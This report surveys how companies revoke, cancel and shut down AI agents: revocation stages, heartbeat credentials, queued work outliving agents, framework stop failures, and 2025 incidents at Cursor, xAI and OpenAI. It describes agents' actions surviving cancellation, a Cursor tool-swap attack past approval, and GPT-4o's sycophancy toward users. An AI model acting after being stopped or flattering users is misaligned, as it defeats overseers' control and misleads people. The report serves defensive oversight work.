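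A limit on the number of calls, which South also recommends, works no matter how fast the agent is. But an invoice agent with a 50-call token would have to renew it every 25 seconds, so it would depend on the issuer even more than an agent with a one-minute token. An agent with several such tokens also has a separate allowance for each.

### Six stages of a revocation

A company with many agents may run several gateways, which often keep local copies of permissions so that they don't have to ask the issuer about every call. When the company revokes a permission, each gateway has to update its copy. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines what evidence a company needs before it can say that they all have. The study divides a revocation into six stages:

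| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has placed a signed event in a queue that survives a restart |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the permission and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | Nobody has used the permission to change anything during a stated period after the revocation |

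Receivers and gateways are separate programs here. A receiver takes events from the issuer and passes them on to its gateways.

A revocation *e* is complete for an observation period *W* if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway *g* has reached both C4 and C5. In the study's notation, where *G(e)* is the set of gateways that might accept the permission:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ ⋀ (C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)) for all g in G(e)

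The formula omits C1 to C3 because they describe progress toward the gateways. They help an administrator find where a revocation got stuck, but they cannot establish that it is complete. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. In one, every gateway installs the revocation and refuses the agent. In the other, a message between a receiver and a gateway is lost, and the agent uses that gateway to change a file. The records from C0 to C3 are identical in both cases, so an observer who sees only those records cannot tell whether the revocation is complete.

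The proof has exceptions. The observer could rely on the earlier records if every message were certain to arrive within a known time, or if gateways refused calls whenever they lacked current information.

Receipts from every gateway are better evidence, but the agent may still have changed something before a slow gateway caught up. The definition therefore includes C5, which requires checking the files or accounts themselves. The researchers compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven others, and one that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. The full definition classified all eight cases correctly. The researchers designed the cases themselves, so the counts illustrate the kinds of mistakes but don't measure how common they are.

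### Blocking one receiver's path

The main experiment used 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight ran gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source login server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that made the test calls and the program that introduced the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

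In each trial, the researchers ended a login session in Keycloak, which pushed a session-revoked event to both receivers. They then sent 225 calls that relied on the revoked permission, 112 to create a file and 113 to add a row to a database.

To create the fault, the researchers used a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the test calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. The researchers later removed the rule and repeated the calls.

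| Condition | Did receiver B accept and store the event? | Receipts from receiver B's gateways | Calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Path blocked | Yes | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
| Path restored | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

With the path blocked, Keycloak correctly recorded that it had delivered the event, but four gateways still accepted the permission. An administrator who looked only at Keycloak's record would have thought the agent had lost its access. All 112 calls sent to those four gateways created a file or a row. The researchers counted these changes in the file service and the database instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

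The design fixed the share of successful calls at 49.78%, because receiver B had half the gateways and the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to them in advance. If receiver B had been responsible for only two gateways, about a quarter of the calls would have succeeded. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often revocations fail, or how much access usually survives when they do. The experiment gave the same result in all 30 runs on each of two sets of machines. This makes an accidental equipment fault unlikely, but it doesn't show how often such a path breaks in a working company.

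In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the gateways' decision software with Open Policy Agent, an independent program for enforcing access rules. They blocked updates to the copy that controlled the file service, and all 112 file calls succeeded. The problem therefore isn't limited to the gateway software they had written. However, they also wrote the connecting code for this test and ran the test on a single machine.

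In another test, receiver B polled Keycloak for the event, and its gateway started refusing calls once the answer arrived. But polling doesn't automatically repair the fault, because Keycloak no longer keeps an event for collection after pushing it and receiving an acknowledgement. To repair missed revocations, a company needs a process that detects missing receipts from gateways, or a separate record of revocations that the gateways can read.

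Liu and colleagues built a program that watches for missing receipts. An administrator registers the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period. The program reports that a revocation is complete only when the period has ended and it has every receipt and evidence that all the calls failed. If a call succeeds before a late receipt arrives, the program keeps reporting a violation even after the receipt arrives. It can't detect a gateway that the administrator forgot to register, so the company still needs an accurate list of every place that accepts an agent's permissions.

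### The same fault with a live agent

The test calls in the main experiment came from a fixed list, whereas an agent can change its plans when a service refuses it. The researchers therefore ran an agent on ten tasks from MCPMark, a public set of tests that involve files and databases. They held back the result of the agent's first tool call, ended its Keycloak session and waited for both receivers to confirm the event before letting the agent continue. They ran each task twice with normal enforcement and twice with the fault.

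With normal enforcement, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. With the fault, it made 344 more calls across 18 runs, and the gateways allowed all of them. These calls produced 145 effects, 66 in files and 79 in databases. The other calls presumably only read information or failed to change anything.

The two totals come from different sets of calls, so they can't be compared as failure rates. An agent may give up when its calls fail, so by letting calls succeed, the fault also gave the agent more opportunities to act. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, and completed only 4 of 60 task runs across all conditions. The choice of model doesn't affect the gateway result, because a gateway with an outdated permission accepts the call whichever model makes it, but a newer model would probably make a different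 number of calls and changes.

### Two hypotheses that failed

The researchers also tested whether a better way of distributing revocations would require too many messages. They simulated ten methods with 1,000 gateways, some of which couldn't receive events by the usual path. Their preferred method pushed each event directly and also let gateways recover missed events from one another or from a shared log. They compared it with log polling, in which every gateway regularly checks a signed list of revocations. Before the test, they set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway.

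| Gateways with a blocked path | Method | Unauthorised calls per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

With half the paths blocked, push with repair exceeded the message limit and failed the test. Log polling passed both times but allowed far more unauthorised calls. The researchers chose this limit themselves, and a company that pays suppliers through its gateways might accept three or four extra messages to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls. The failure does show that repair takes more messages as more paths break, which is when the company needs it most.

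The same simulation included services that check every call with the issuer. These services used 600 messages per gateway. When 20% of the paths were blocked and services refused calls they couldn't check, availability fell by 20%.

The other hypothesis was that scheduling based on risk would reduce both harm and the number of unauthorised effects by at least 30% compared with treating all cases alike. The researchers tested this on 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, with 3,436 tool calls. Both measures were slightly worse under risk-based scheduling, but the differences were too small and uncertain to conclude that the method is harmful. The results of the blocked-path experiment don't depend on either hypothesis.

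### Credentials that need a regular heartbeat

The gateways in the experiment kept accepting the agent because they hadn't received a message to stop. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes that services instead accept an agent only while it can show a recent message that allows it to continue. Such a system "fails closed", meaning that it refuses access when information is missing.

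The proposal is for a parent agent that directs several child agents:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat, a short message with the number of the current ten-second interval, and sends it to its children.
2. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the child belongs to that parent, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.

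The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do this without contacting the issuer. If somebody stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and services refuse all its children within a fixed time:

W ≤ 30 + 10 + ε seconds

Here, 30 seconds is the maximum age of a heartbeat, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. The extra ten seconds are needed because a heartbeat records only its interval, not the exact time. With accurate clocks, an agent that makes two calls a second can make about 80 more calls, compared with ten after a prompt event and 1,810 with a 15-minute token. In the gateway experiment, blocking receiver B would not have extended the access of an agent that needed heartbeats and had stopped getting them.

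Deochake tested this with five GPT-4o mini agents, using settings that should stop them within 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, the agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. Deochake calls the 40-second limit a 90-fold improvement, but this compares it with one-hour tokens that nobody actively revokes. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement would be about 7.5-fold, and a revocation event that arrives promptly would be faster than the heartbeats.

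The parent cuts off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, while its siblings keep getting them. Deochake doesn't report a test of this, and the design seems to have a gap because the parent sends every child the same heartbeat. An excluded agent that gets a copy from a sibling would still pass the service's checks, and in one of the proposed distribution methods, agents forward heartbeats to one another. The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat for each child. This looks practical for a few hundred agents, since each heartbeat took about 0.05 milliseconds in Deochake's tests.

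The scheme also depends on the parent's signing key. A thief who copies it can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the company then has to send every service a message to reject the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit rises from 40 seconds to 70. If the clock is fast, the service may refuse agents that should have access.

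### What failing closed costs the other agents

When heartbeats stop, a service can't tell whether someone revoked an agent or the network failed. With the recommended settings, 40 seconds without heartbeats stops every agent under the same parent, including those nobody wanted to revoke. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work. If the invoice, support and search agents share a parent, a fault in that parent stops all three, just as deleting their shared API key did.

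Occasional lost messages do much less harm. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, or about 260 a day for an agent that makes two calls a second. The simulation treated each loss as independent, whereas a real network fault often blocks many messages in a row. In another simulation, each agent forwarded heartbeats to three others. About 11% of the agents were in groups that no heartbeat reached, so they lost access even when no messages were lost. Forwarding to five others solved the problem in that simulated network.

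A company can keep agents running through longer interruptions by giving them heartbeats for future intervals or by having services accept older heartbeats. But if agents can work through a ten-minute outage without any contact, an agent the company has just revoked may also keep working for about ten minutes. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes avoids this trade-off, as long as the same fault doesn't block both.

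Deochake argues that failing closed is the right default when an agent could do irreversible harm. This is convincing for the invoice agent, because a supplier can usually wait a few minutes for its money and the company may never recover a false payment. The argument is less convincing for the support agent when that agent is only looking up opening hours or a published price. The company could require heartbeats for payments and accept ordinary tokens for harmless lookups. It could also give the invoice agent its own parent, so that a fault there doesn't affect the support agent.

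Heartbeats also leave no record that a particular gateway has enforced a revocation, which is partly why the heartbeat method failed the requirements in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. It also used 12 messages per gateway, more than their limit of 8.1. A company that has to prove when an agent lost access would still need receipts and a check for later changes.

Most companies can get much of the benefit by combining revocation events with short-lived tokens. The invoice agent then loses access within seconds if the event arrives, or when its token expires if the event gets lost. This works only if the gateways check the expiry time themselves and don't keep a permission in their local copies past that time. Neither method cancels a payment that the bank accepted before the agent lost access.

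## Work that continues after an agent is stopped

An agent can start work that another program finishes. If the invoice agent puts a payment in a queue, a separate program will later send it to the bank, even if the agent has stopped running and lost its token. To prevent the payment, the company has to block it at a step it has not yet passed.

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority in use.

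| Carrier | Example | Why it outlasts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A payment waiting for the program that sends payments to the bank | That program has its own credential |
| Scheduled job | A payment due every month | A scheduler starts it |
| Callback | A delivery company's system reports that goods have arrived, which triggers a payment | The outside system makes the call |
| Reservation | Money the bank has set aside until someone confirms a payment | The bank keeps the record |
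| Sub-agent | A helper that checks invoices on another machine | It runs as a separate process |
| Derived credential | A narrower token that the agent passed to the helper | It may stay valid after someone revokes the first token |

The software that runs an agent may not keep reliable track of its scheduled and background tasks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that scheduled tasks survived when someone suspended and resumed a session, although one surviving task didn't run without an interactive screen. It also found that the commands for listing and stopping background work were unreliable. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, checked a self-built agent program against a list of 30 rules. The program failed the rule about stopping, which mainly requires that no new tool or request starts after a stop.

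### Cancelled, revoked, exited and paid

Suppose the invoice agent approves a payment of $8,000 at 14:00. The bank reserves the money, and the agent's software puts a message in the payment queue. Two minutes later the finance department notices that the supplier doesn't exist, and the security team responds:

- At 14:03 the team cancels the agent's task, and the software acknowledges the cancellation.
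- At 14:04 it revokes the agent's token, and the issuer reports success.
- At 14:05 it stops the agent's process, and the server confirms that the process has exited.

At 14:10 the payment program takes the message from the queue and confirms the reservation, and the bank pays.

All three confirmations were correct. But the agent had finished its part by 14:00, and the payment program logs in to the bank with its own credential, so revoking the agent's token didn't affect the payment. Zhu and Wang use a similar case, with a queued message and a reservation, to show that all three confirmations together don't prove that an agent's work has stopped.

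Emptying the queue would also delete any refunds that the support agent had put there, so the team needs to know which messages depend on the invoice agent's authority.

Cancellation is a request for software to stop a piece of work, and revocation withdraws permission to do more. A company can cancel one task without changing the agent's permissions. It can also revoke a permission while a task that no longer needs it continues.

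Cancelling a task is often only a request that it stop. With Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a tool server can answer a long-running call with a task handle, which the agent's software uses to check on the task or cancel it. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# software describes this cancellation as cooperative, meaning that the server passes a signal to the tool and the tool has to respond to it. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling an agent's task says only that the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation, which leaves open the possibility that the work continues.

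According to the defence company Anduril's *CancelTask* page, its task manager immediately cancels a task that it hasn't yet sent to an agent. Once it has sent the task, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible. If it isn't, the agent has to report an error that explains why, so the operator at least knows that the task is still running.

### Stop functions in six frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tools and provides functions for pausing and cancelling. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small programs without a language model and recorded when each action took effect.

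| Operator's step | Failure | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a run | An action takes effect after the caller sees the cancellation | All six frameworks |
| Set a time limit | An action takes effect after the caller sees the timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| Pause for approval | Another action in the same step takes effect during the pause | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
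| Resume after approval | An action from before the pause runs a second time | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |

When an action ran past its time limit, CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline and still couldn't prevent the action.

Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. In the Python frameworks, it failed for tools that ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. The framework reported the cancellation, but the tool kept running until it finished. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped in all three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even tools written in the equivalent way kept running. An operator may therefore find that the same cancel button stops one of an agent's tools but not another, with nothing on the screen to distinguish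 them.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows, which delivers cancellations only to tasks that regularly report that they are still running. A task that sent these reports stopped when cancelled, but the same task without them completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation.

"Cancelled" may mean only that the framework has stopped waiting. An operator can find out whether a payment went through by checking with the bank or in the accounts. Anyone who resumes a LangGraph agent should also check for duplicate payments. A rejection can also come too late if the action took effect while the approval request was still on the screen.

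Khan ran four real models in LangGraph, 300 times each, to see whether they trigger the approval failure. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accounted for 133 of those runs and a DeepSeek model for none. The failure can occur only when a model requests a sensitive action together with another one, and it occurred every time a model did so.

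Khan chose tasks likely to produce such requests, so 215 in 1,200 isn't an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary work. In a separate customer-service benchmark, models requested sensitive actions in 71 batches. None of those batches included a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o sometimes requested two sensitive actions at once. Khan also found 13 public reports of these failures from other people, but only two concerned cancellation.

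### A check outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program to which every tool must send a request before changing anything. Each request names the agent's run and the action, so SoundGate can detect repeated requests. It holds an action until someone approves it, then releases it only once. If someone rejects the action, SoundGate keeps blocking it. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate blocks all later requests from that run, including those from a tool still working in the background.

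With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate also blocked the other failures that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 of the legitimate changes that the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the check, that tool can still act after a cancellation. Khan therefore suggests having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so that an unconnected tool fails instead of bypassing the check.

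SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released, so the outcome for the queued payment depends on when SoundGate is checked. If the agent's software checks with SoundGate only before adding a message to the queue, SoundGate releases the message at 14:00, and the cancellation at 14:03 comes too late. If the payment program checks with SoundGate before contacting the bank, SoundGate can block the payment at 14:10. The message must then identify the run it came from so that SoundGate can connect it with the cancelled run.

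### Closing effects at one service

It may be possible to prevent an effect well after the permission check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last moment when anyone can do so the effect frontier. Authority a service has already granted is "effect-closed" when it can no longer cause anything the application would reject. A service can reach effect closure while acceptable work continues.

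Santos-Grueiro tested this in widely used server software. In each trial, he paused some work after it was authorised, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the software to report success, and then let the paused work continue.

| Software | Report | What happened afterward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | New requests refused | The old request created its record in 30 of 30 trials | Check the permission again later in the request |
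| NATS, which passes messages between programs | No messages stored or pending | A program that had already received a message published its result in 30 of 30 trials | Wait for that program to finish |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Permission deleted | A server that hadn't yet applied the deletion let a request through in 10 of 10 trials | Refuse new requests and wait for earlier ones to finish |

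In these trials, the repairs prevented every unwanted effect and let all the authorised work finish. Santos-Grueiro delayed the work on purpose, so the results show that such effects can happen but don't measure how often.

In Kafka, a request that had passed its check before the deletion could still write its message after every server had applied the deletion. Santos-Grueiro had at first thought that Kafka was safe by that point. Receipts from every gateway, as in the eight-gateway experiment, could miss such a request.

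A revocation can wait for old work to finish without stopping unrelated work. In the Kafka repair, each request registers before it writes, and the revocation waits only for requests that used the withdrawn permission. Santos-Grueiro delayed one such request for at least a second and a half. Unrelated requests finished during the delay in all four runs, but had to wait in all four with a cruder version that blocked the whole server. The full repair reduced Kafka's throughput by 15–19% in a small test installation.

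GitHub needed a different repair, because its official MCP tool can merge a proposed code change without specifying the reviewed version. If the code changes just before the merge, the tool merges the new version. GitHub's own interface can limit the merge to the reviewed version. Permissions that fix a payment's recipient and amount, such as ToolFence's, work similarly. They wouldn't stop the $8,000 payment, because it matches what the agent approved.

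### Retiring one source of authority

Closing each service separately isn't enough when work moves between them. The invoice agent's software may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment service that it has nothing waiting, while a payment is on its way from one to the other. Zhu and Wang's protocol coordinates the shutdown across services. Suppose the company has recorded the invoice agent's authority as version 7:

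1. **Retire the authority.** A permanent record marks version 7 as retired. In the same step, the system fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 7.
2. **Stop new grants.** Nobody can create, pass on or widen a permission under version 7 from then on. Work that already has permission can still go ahead.
3. **Place a barrier at each service that can still act.** The payment service records the barrier in its own log and refuses any later request that depends on version 7. If it accepted a payment before the barrier, it issues a receipt that identifies the payment and shows that the payment came first.
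4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique number, and the system must establish that a listed service accepted it, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired.
5. **Move shared work where possible.** If another valid authority also covers a task, as it may for the shared search agent, the system switches the task to that authority in a single step. A task that still needs version 7 can't continue.
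6. **Check the reports.** Each service signs a report of its barrier, its remaining work and its messages. A separate program compares the reports and gives a verdict.

If the payment service places its barrier at 14:06, it refuses the queued payment at 14:10. If the payment program had presented the message at 14:05, the service could still have accepted it, even though the company had already retired version 7, because retiring the authority and blocking its use are separate events. The receipts cover the time between the two.

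The barrier can recognise the payment only if the message still names version 7 when it arrives. Every queue and program along the way has to preserve that information, and many existing queues probably don't.

### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and version 7 can't cause any new effect at the listed services | The payment service refused the queued payment, and nothing else remains |
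| Not quiescent | Something that depends on version 7 is still live | The payment is in the queue with no recorded outcome |
| Indeterminate | Nobody has found live work, but evidence is missing or contradictory | The bank won't say whether it still holds a reservation |

If one service reports live work and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the company already knows that some work is still running. If no service reports live work but the bank never responds, the verdict stays "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

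The operator's next step depends on which status applies. If it is "not quiescent", there is something to stop or move to another authority, and if it is "indeterminate", someone has to get the missing information or isolate the service. A system with only "stopped" and "running" would have to list the silent bank as one or the other, and listing it as "stopped" would be dangerous.

### Seventeen tests and 44 altered records

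Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on one local system, with a worker process that had already scheduled an action. In the main comparison, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| Steps taken | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted |
| Cancellation and retirement of the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retirement and a barrier | 2 | Refused |

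The worker did the same thing each time, so the comparison shows that the barrier stopped the action. The barrier also worked after a restart and, in a separate case, with a process that had started before the authority was retired and still had old information.

The other ten cases tested the remaining rules. Two cases with missing evidence were classified as "indeterminate", and two with unfinished work as "not quiescent". In another, work moved successfully to a second authority. All 17 cases produced the outcome Zhu and Wang had specified in advance.

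A separately written checker examined the records of the 17 cases and reached the same result for each. Zhu and Wang then made 44 altered records, for instance by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the retirement, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that they wouldn't reveal the tampering. The checker rejected all 44, so it must have tested whether the events made sense, not just whether the fingerprints matched.

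These tests are good evidence that the program follows its own rules in the situations its designers thought of. They don't establish that the protocol works with a real bank, queue or agent platform, because the actions were harmless local records and the tests contacted no outside service. The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which applies only if every service records its work completely and enforces its barrier.

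### Services that can't answer

Some outside services offer no way to list pending work, block it or confirm that it has expired. Zhu and Wang prove that no outside checker can reliably determine whether work on such a service has stopped. Suppose the checker sees the same evidence in two cases, but in one of them a delayed callback will make a payment tomorrow. The checker must return the same result in both. If it returns "quiescent", it is wrong about the case with the callback. If it doesn't, it fails to confirm that work has stopped in the other case.

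Companies might get this verdict often. Santos-Grueiro checked whether eight operations had enough evidence to analyse, and seven did not. The sample was meant to test how the method handles missing evidence, not to estimate how common the problem is. Still, a company that relies on many outside services should ask about pending work before it connects an agent to them.

The protocol also doesn't reverse anything. If the bank accepted the payment before the barrier, the final verdict can still be "quiescent", with a receipt for the $8,000. The company then has to ask for its money back separately. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that, when nobody can cancel a call, the system record a compensating action or a limited repair plan. For the false payment, the record could name who has to contact the bank and by when.

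The most demanding requirement is a complete register of the services, queues and other routes by which the agent can act. If the company lists a service that can't respond, the verdict is "indeterminate", which at least warns the operator. If it omits a service, the verdict may be "quiescent" while that service still has a payment scheduled. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the register is complete. Someone therefore has to update the register whenever the agent gets a new tool or starts using a new queue, and a change made during a shutdown means starting the shutdown again.

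A company can use part of the protocol without the rest. If it runs its own payment program, it can label each queued payment with the agent that requested it and have the program check that agent's authority just before contacting the bank. This would have stopped the $8,000 payment and left the support agent's refunds in the queue. The company still wouldn't know whether the invoice agent had left work anywhere else.

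## Three changes that escaped review in 2025: a tool, a prompt and a model

A company usually cuts off an agent after noticing something wrong, but it may not notice when somebody changes the agent itself. The invoice agent can get a different tool, a reworded prompt or a newer model and keep the identity and permissions that the company approved for the old version. In 2025, a tool change got past the checks at Cursor, a prompt change got past those at xAI, and a model change got past those at OpenAI.

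### Cursor: approval attached to a name

Cursor is a program for writing code with a language model. It connects to tools through MCP, and developers on the same project often share a configuration file that lists them. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the tool on the developer's computer. The first time a developer opened a project with a new entry, Cursor asked whether to allow that entry.

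Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu found that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name (*CVE-2025-54136*, 2025). If someone later replaced the command under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking again. Anyone who could edit the shared project could therefore add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a harmful one. Every time the colleague opened the project, the harmful tool would run with their access, which on a developer's computer may include source code and cloud credentials.

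The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The changed tool can't run until the developer approves it.

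This rule is easy to enforce because a program only has to compare two texts. But it will interrupt developers over changes that make no difference, and NIST has warned that too many requests make people careless. The comparison seems to cover only the configuration. If an entry starts a program stored in a separate file, someone could change that file without changing the entry.

### Grok: an instruction that bypassed review

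Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. In May 2025, xAI already had a review process for changes to this prompt.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. These replies had apparently stopped by the next day, and xAI published an explanation that evening.

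In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the employee, give the exact wording of the change or explain how it got past review, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would have stopped the change.

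xAI had been through something similar in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users spotted the instruction because they could already read Grok's prompt. Publishing a prompt can help people find a bad change quickly, but only after it has gone live.

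In July, two months after xAI promised the controls, Grok began praising Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed this to a code update late on 7 July that had brought discarded instructions back into use. The instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, keep its reply engaging, and not be afraid of offending people. In threads that contained extremist posts, Grok repeated the extremism. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

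A check on edits to the prompt might have missed the July change, because it came from other code that affected what the model was told. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to see the complete instructions as the model received them. Reading them might not have been enough, since none of them mentions extremism. xAI identified the responsible lines only by experiment, for instance by removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changed. The software developer Simon Willison recommended that xAI's published copy of the prompt, which was then updated by hand, update automatically whenever the company deploys a new one.

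### GPT-4o: a model that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

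OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this version, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

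Nobody bypassed the review in this case. OpenAI ran its usual checks and then made a decision:

| Check | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good | Favoured launch |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm caused by malicious users | OpenAI reported no failures | Could have blocked the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version | Persuaded OpenAI to launch |
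| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Tests for sycophancy | The launch process had none | None |

OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision, but the testers' warning was vague. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had good figures and no agreed rule for delaying a launch because testers felt uneasy. It could have asked the testers to find out what was bothering them before it released the model to everyone.

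By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could change the prompt faster than the model, so it used the prompt change as a temporary measure.

OpenAI then changed its launch review so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The company added tests for sycophancy and planned, for some launches, an extra trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes had said too little. It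 promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

### The same identity after the change

In these two incidents, people were using Grok and GPT-4o as chat products. The harm came from what the chatbots wrote, and neither company reported that its chatbot had misused a credential. But the same changes can be made to an agent that has credentials without changing its identity or permissions.

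The support agent may refund up to $50 to customers with an open ticket. Suppose the supplier of its model releases an update as sycophantic as GPT-4o was in April 2025, and the agent starts giving refunds to anyone who complains persistently. Its token is still valid, every refund is below the limit, and the log shows the agent's usual name. The permission check allows the refunds because it was designed to stop ones that are too large, not ones that are unjustified. Microsoft's Entra also issues tokens without checking which prompt or model the agent is using.

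The limit keeps each loss small, but nobody will think to revoke the agent's access until someone notices that the number of refunds has risen.

A bad change is harder to notice and repair in an agent than in a chatbot. People saw Grok's replies on a public network and complained within hours, and ChatGPT's users could tell that the new version was flattering them. An invoice agent works at night, and the only outsider who sees a false payment may be the person receiving it. Restoring the old version also helps less. OpenAI's rollback gave users better answers, but a company that restores its old invoice agent still has to recover the money the new one wrongly paid out.

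### What to check after a change

Reapproval means deciding whether a changed agent may keep its access. Whoever decides needs to know what has changed and how the agent now behaves. The most useful checks depend on which part changed.

| Change | What to compare | Tests to repeat | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Its command or address, inputs, description and required permissions | Calls to a test copy of the service, including ones it should refuse | The earlier tool, if its supplier still offers it |
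| Prompt | The complete instructions that the model receives | Every kind of task, including those the change wasn't meant to affect | The earlier prompt, if the company kept it |
| Model | The exact version and the supplier's notes | All tasks, use of tools and attempts to mislead the agent | The earlier model, until its supplier retires it |

A prompt change meant to improve one part of an agent's work can harm another. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) describes an agent that sends customers' support tickets to one of four teams. A manager wants more tickets about the company's API to go to the platform team, so she adds a rule that any ticket mentioning usage or rate limits belongs there. The company charges by usage, so tickets about bills mention usage too, and the rule would send them to the platform team as well.

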